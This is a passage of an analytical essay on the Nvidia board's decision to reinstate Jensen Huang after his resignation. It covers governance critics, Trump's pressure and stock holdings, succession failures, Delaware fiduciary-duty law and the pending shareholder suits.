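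### The charge that the board gave in

Kathleen Day, the Johns Hopkins lecturer, told Huamani and Chan that it was "crazy" to bow to pressure and bring back someone who had hurt the company's reputation. Peter Cohan of Babson College thought the directors should have heard the president out and then kept searching for a new chief executive. He said they had endangered the company by giving in, because Huang had now seen that he could do anything he wanted.

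Charles Elson, a governance expert formerly at the University of Delaware, told Bomey that the decision showed "a total lack of backbone". Peter Jaworski, who teaches business ethics at Georgetown, asked what limits the board could still place on Huang's behavior. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale said the whole board should resign.

These critics make a stronger case about the future than about the vote itself. A board controls a chief executive mainly through its power to dismiss him, and Huang knows that these directors let him go and took him back within two weeks. Kahl asks whether they could realistically remove him a second time. If they could not, he argues, the findings of their investigation can no longer affect whether Huang keeps his job. By reinstating Huang before they had those findings, the directors chose to "roll the dice" on them, as the Columbia law professor Eric Talley put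 it to the New York Times.

It is harder to tell whether the directors gave in or changed their minds, since either way they would have listened to the president and then voted for Huang. The difference is whether they would have taken him back without the campaign. *5 reasons Nvidia changed its mind about Jensen Huang* (Scribner, 2026) lists Trump's push, the market losses, the backlash from Silicon Valley, the difficulty of replacing a founder, and a compromise that kept the investigation open. Trump's push and the Silicon Valley backlash were outside pressure. Any board would have to weigh the other three, including the losses, which were some evidence of what Huang's absence was costing shareholders.

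Trump may also have promised the directors leniency. *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal interview with Trump, reports that he said he had assured the board that his administration would not punish Nvidia for possible violations of export controls or securities laws if it rehired Huang. Nvidia's press release does not mention this assurance. The account is a paraphrase, and Trump's exact words might have been vaguer. If it is accurate, the directors were weighing a promise of leniency as well as advice about security, which would help explain their vote but make it hard to call independent.

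*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath on 3 December that Trump had called him twice while he was out of office, and that Vance had offered to make officials available to give the board assurances about his return. Trump has said that the directors asked for the security assurance. Both men may be right, but if Vance offered first, the directors' request is weaker evidence that they were checking for themselves.

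### Long service and a missing successor

Long service can compromise a director who meets every formal test of independence. Nada Kakabadse, a professor of governance at Henley Business School, told Huamani and Chan that directors should serve eight years at most, after which "they really become not independent anymore". Five of the ten directors who voted had served longer: the four who joined in the 1990s, and Dawn Hudson, who joined in 2013.

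Friendship may have made the reversal easier for the veteran directors, but it does not explain why the whole board first let Huang go and then took him back. A director who has worked with a founder for thirty years may find it painful to dismiss him and hard to imagine the company without him. But the other five directors, who had been on the board for between four months and seven years, voted the same way as the veterans, and the veterans had joined everyone else in accepting his resignation on 11 November.

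Day said shareholders should demand a new board. They will vote on every director in June, but the board may change sooner. *NVIDIA's Board Is Reportedly Weighing a Shake-Up* (Pritchard, 2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that Nvidia may add or replace directors.

Kahl thinks the deeper failure came years earlier. He accepts that bringing Huang back may well have been the directors' least damaging choice on 22 November, but asks why they had so few others. Huang was 63 and had run the company since 1993. Illness or an accident could have removed him at any time, so the directors should have had a successor whom investors would trust.

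They did have Colette Kress, who took over within hours and raised the forecasts five days later. But Scribner reported that some people worried she could not match Huang's technical ability. The board had not presented her as the next chief executive, and the fall in the share price suggests that investors did not see her that way. Elson told Bomey that the reinstatement undermined her and that he would leave if he were her.

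The board's best excuse is that it had no good alternative to Huang. Directors can fairly say this, but finding an alternative in advance is among a board's main duties. If they do not prepare a successor now, they will again have no good alternative the next time he gets into trouble.

### A president's part in choosing a chief executive

The Business Times' *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers* (2026) quotes Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, who sees the episode as typical of an administration that likes "interfering directly with corporate management decisions". Jeffrey Gordon of Columbia University calls the approach "Presidentialism". In that account, it is most evident where a powerful chief executive forms a close bond with Trump and can use it to escape the board's control.

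Normally a chief executive answers to the directors, who answer to shareholders. A chief executive protected by the president has less to fear from his board, and directors who want to discipline him have to consider what the government might do to the company. Daniel Kinderman, a political scientist at the University of Delaware, told Huamani and Chan that this was "the mark of crony capitalism" and might encourage other elected officials to act more aggressively toward companies.

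Trump had intervened in companies before, as Osmonbekov recounts. In 2025 he called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over alleged conflicts of interest involving China. He dropped the demand after meeting Tan, and weeks later the government took a 10% stake in Intel. The government also obtained a veto over certain decisions at U.S. Steel when it approved the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The Council on Foreign Relations counted 49 investments, worth $30.8 billion, that the administration had announced since January 2025.

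In those cases the government at least obtained formal rights, as a shareholder or as a condition of approving a sale. Trump claimed no such right over Nvidia's choice of leader. He persuaded the directors to reverse a decision they had announced to investors, and neither shareholders nor a court could review what he told them.

His own investments make this worse. His disclosed Nvidia holdings grew from between $615,000 and $1.3 million at the end of 2024 to between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, according to Madhani and Rugaber. The share price did not rise nearly that much, so his accounts must have bought many more shares. They bought another $152,004 to $380,000 worth in September 2026, two months before Huang resigned, Osmonbekov reports. A holding of the size he disclosed would have gained about $4 million to $18 million on the day Huang returned.

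The White House denies that Trump has any say in the portfolio. Its spokesman Davis Ingle said that computer models run it by copying recognized indexes. Nvidia is so large that any fund tracking the American market would own a lot of it. That is a good reason to doubt that Trump traded on what he knew. But he still has a conflict of interest, because he profits when he makes his shares more valuable, even if he cannot sell them. There is no evidence that the money influenced him, and he had political reasons to act anyway.

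Politicians in both parties objected. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Democrat due to chair the Banking Committee, called the reinstatement "reckless" and said the directors still owed Congress answers. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York wanted Huang and the board to testify in public. "A boardroom vote does not resolve a national security risk," she said. Mollman and Feldman report that the Republican Pete Ricketts called for the directors to be subpoenaed at the hearing on 3 December. If Warren agrees once she is chair, the directors may have to answer questions under oath that they have so far declined to answer for reporters.

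Basu argues that Trump has staked the government's credibility on Huang. If investigators find that the Megaspeed executive obtained secrets from Huang, the president will have to explain both his assurance and the directors' reliance on it. Primack (2026), in *The Jensen Huang saga is short on answers, long on speculation*, adds that if Nvidia and its chief executive are too big to fail, the public deserves to know what happened.

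### The case for taking Huang back

The directors were responsible for shareholders' money, and Nvidia's market value fell by as much as $1.2 trillion in the eight days after Huang resigned, according to Khomyn. David Russell of the brokerage TradeStation told 财联社 that so much market value had never before depended on one executive. If the board had kept Huang out on principle, shareholders, including pension savers, would have lost money.

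Huang's record supports the investors who wanted him back. He had built a maker of graphics chips for games into a company worth about $4 trillion and had bet on AI long before most rivals. Jeffrey Towson, an AI research analyst who used to teach at Peking University, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia without Huang was not the same company and called him "almost a national asset". The directors had watched Huang work for years, so they were better placed than most to judge whether investors were overrating a famous founder.

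When the directors voted, nobody had published evidence that Huang had done anything worse than misbehave in his private life and hide it. The suspicion of spying was about the Megaspeed executive and remains unproven. A board that permanently excludes a chief executive because of an accusation against somebody else risks a serious injustice. Much of what has weakened Huang's position, including his testimony and Teter's, came after the vote.

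In that testimony, Huang told the Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", and maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report that he had acknowledged knowing that Nvidia's processors had been smuggled into China. His words were less damning than some accounts suggest, because what he believed in December 2026 does not establish what he knew when Nvidia was selling to Megaspeed. After the hearing, legal experts thought he would probably avoid indictment but could lose his security clearance (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony raises questions about possible legal fallout*). Losing it would be awkward for the administration, which had just vouched for him.

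The White House argued that Huang was too valuable to lose over his private life. Trump told CNBC that "we have to protect our geniuses", and that Huang's case differed from other corporate scandals because of the "vast amount of knowledge in his brain". If the United States is competing with China in AI, a president has a legitimate interest in who runs the company that supplies most of the chips. But Trump also told CNBC that Huang had been "exonerated". Scribner noted that Trump gave no specifics, and no agency has announced such a finding.

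Other boards have been stricter. Brian Krzanich of Intel (2018), Steve Easterbrook of McDonald's (2019) and Bernard Looney of BP (2023) all lost their jobs as chief executive over relationships with colleagues, and none of them got his job back. BP later concluded that Looney had misled its directors about his relationships. Elson makes a similar accusation against Huang, saying that he "hid the affair from the board". Trump would reply that none of those men mattered as much to his company. That may be true, but it means that a company's rules apply least to its most powerful employee.

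Support for the board came mostly from investors. Brad Gerstner and Gavin Baker, whom The Straits Times had described as major shareholders, reportedly worked for Huang's return. Glen Smith, chief investment officer of GDS Wealth Management, called the decision "shocking" but welcomed the end of a major uncertainty, according to Xinhua. Among the governance writers, Kahl came closest to defending the directors, conceding that they may have had no better option.

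### What Delaware law requires

Courts would consider a narrower question than the critics do. Kahl explains that Delaware law requires Nvidia's directors to inform themselves properly (the duty of care) and to act for the corporation, not for themselves or at the direction of outsiders (the duty of loyalty).

Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court presumes that the directors met these standards and had no personal stake. A stockholder who sues has to overcome that presumption with facts. If the stockholder shows that most of the directors had a conflict of interest, the directors usually have to prove that both their process and the result were fair.

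The facts on the duty of care are mixed. The directors met Huang several times and heard from senior officials, but they voted before their own investigators had finished and apparently without consulting the company's top managers. To find a breach, a court would have to find them grossly negligent, which is hard to prove. In the best-known case, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Trans Union directors found grossly negligent had approved a sale of the company after a two-hour meeting and without reading the agreement. Nvidia's board had been dealing with Huang's situation for two weeks. Delaware also lets companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large ones have done so.

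A claim of disloyalty would be more dangerous but harder to prove. The four longest-serving directors gained about $2.9 billion between them on 23 November, if they still held the shares they had in March. Courts do not normally count that as a conflict, because every other stockholder gained in the same proportion. Huang also has too few votes to control the board. *Jensen Huang Retains Nvidia Board Nomination Rights* (Smith, 2026) says that his stake may let him nominate two candidates, but shareholders would decide whether to elect them.

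Friendship alone rarely disqualifies a director. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), Delaware's Supreme Court held that moving in the same social and business circles as Martha Stewart did not by itself make directors dependent on her. Since 2025, Delaware law has also presumed that directors of a listed company are disinterested if the board has found them independent under the stock exchange's rules. Nvidia's board made that finding in May for every member then serving except Huang.

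The directors could have given in to Trump's pressure and still been loyal to Nvidia, because the government decides which chips the company may export and they could honestly believe that defying the president would hurt it. They would have breached their duty if they thought Huang was bad for Nvidia and took him back anyway, to please Trump or to spare themselves trouble. Nobody has published evidence of that. On the known facts, a court would probably uphold the reinstatement, even if the critics are right that it was a bad decision.

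The directors may face greater legal risk over what they did before November. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware directors have had to make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks central to their business. They breach this duty if they build no monitoring system or knowingly ignore its warnings. The day before the resignation became public, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) applied the doctrine to Nvidia in *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*. They cite two companies whose directors were sued under it. The board of the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries had no system for monitoring food safety before contaminated products killed customers. Boeing's board had no committee in charge of airplane safety at the time of the 737 MAX crashes, and its directors settled for $237.5 million.

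Nvidia's board was in a better position than either because it had a committee that oversaw trade compliance. The question is whether that committee acted on the warnings. The New York Times reported suspicions about Megaspeed in October 2025. In May 2026 Culper Research, a short seller, alleged "uncomfortably close ties" between Megaspeed's head and Huang. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so directors might reasonably have doubted the allegation, but they could easily have asked Huang about it. Sonnenfeld and Tian want to know whether anyone did, and whether the review that cleared Megaspeed reported to independent directors or to management.

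Kahl points out that such claims rarely succeed. In 2023 a Delaware judge dismissed one against McDonald's directors over sexual harassment at the company, because the complaint itself showed that the directors had responded once they were warned. Nvidia's directors can say they opened an investigation the day Huang admitted his infidelity, but stockholders will reply that the warnings had begun a year earlier.

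### The shareholder lawsuits

Investors had begun suing before Huang returned. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (2026) reports that on 18 November a shareholder named Steve Schnipper sued Huang, Kress and current and former directors in California federal court over the company's statements about Megaspeed. The suit is derivative, meaning that Schnipper sued on Nvidia's behalf and any money recovered would go to the company. Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* describes a California suit, possibly the same one, that accuses directors and executives of making $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring warning signs about the affair. Other investors are seeking compensation for themselves through a securities fraud class action. The Straits Times' *Lawyers suing Nvidia seize 'gold mine' in Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*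 (2026) reports that by 5 December at least four suits accused Nvidia and Huang of misleading investors, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers regarded his Senate testimony as a "gold mine".

On 4 December Rob Jennis, trustee of a trust that owns Nvidia shares, sued over the reinstatement itself in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specializes in company law. His lawyers argue that Trump, by his own account, knew little about the intelligence on the Megaspeed executive, and that the directors knew Trump's endorsement was "no substitute for their own investigation". The Straits Times reports that they also allege the board had found that Huang "had lied to it for a year", which the board has never said publicly. If Jennis can prove this, the directors will have to explain how they became satisfied with Huang's candor within days.

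Jennis will have trouble showing that the reinstatement cost Nvidia money. The shares rose when the board announced it, and a later fall in the price is a loss to shareholders more than to the company. According to The Jerusalem Post, the damages he suggests might include a $290 billion share buyback plan, on the theory that Huang's secrecy had inflated the price the company paid. But the board authorized that plan in 2025, so the loss would come from the concealment, not the November vote.

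Before trial, Jennis has to show that he could sue without first asking the board to do so. Delaware law excuses him from asking if at least half of the directors could not have considered the request impartially. The board has eleven directors now that Huang is back, so Jennis needs six. Huang counts as one, and the four directors from the 1990s might make five if the court accepts that their long association with Huang disqualifies them. For the sixth, Jennis might point to Stephen Neal, whose former law firm has long worked for Nvidia, or Aarti Shah, whose son works there.

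His complaint instead cites each director's vote for Huang as proof that the board "acts at his direction". That reasoning is circular, since directors who sincerely thought Huang was best for Nvidia would have voted the same way. The minutes of the November meetings and the directors' messages to one another would be better evidence, because they might show whether the directors discussed Nvidia's interests or only how to satisfy the president.
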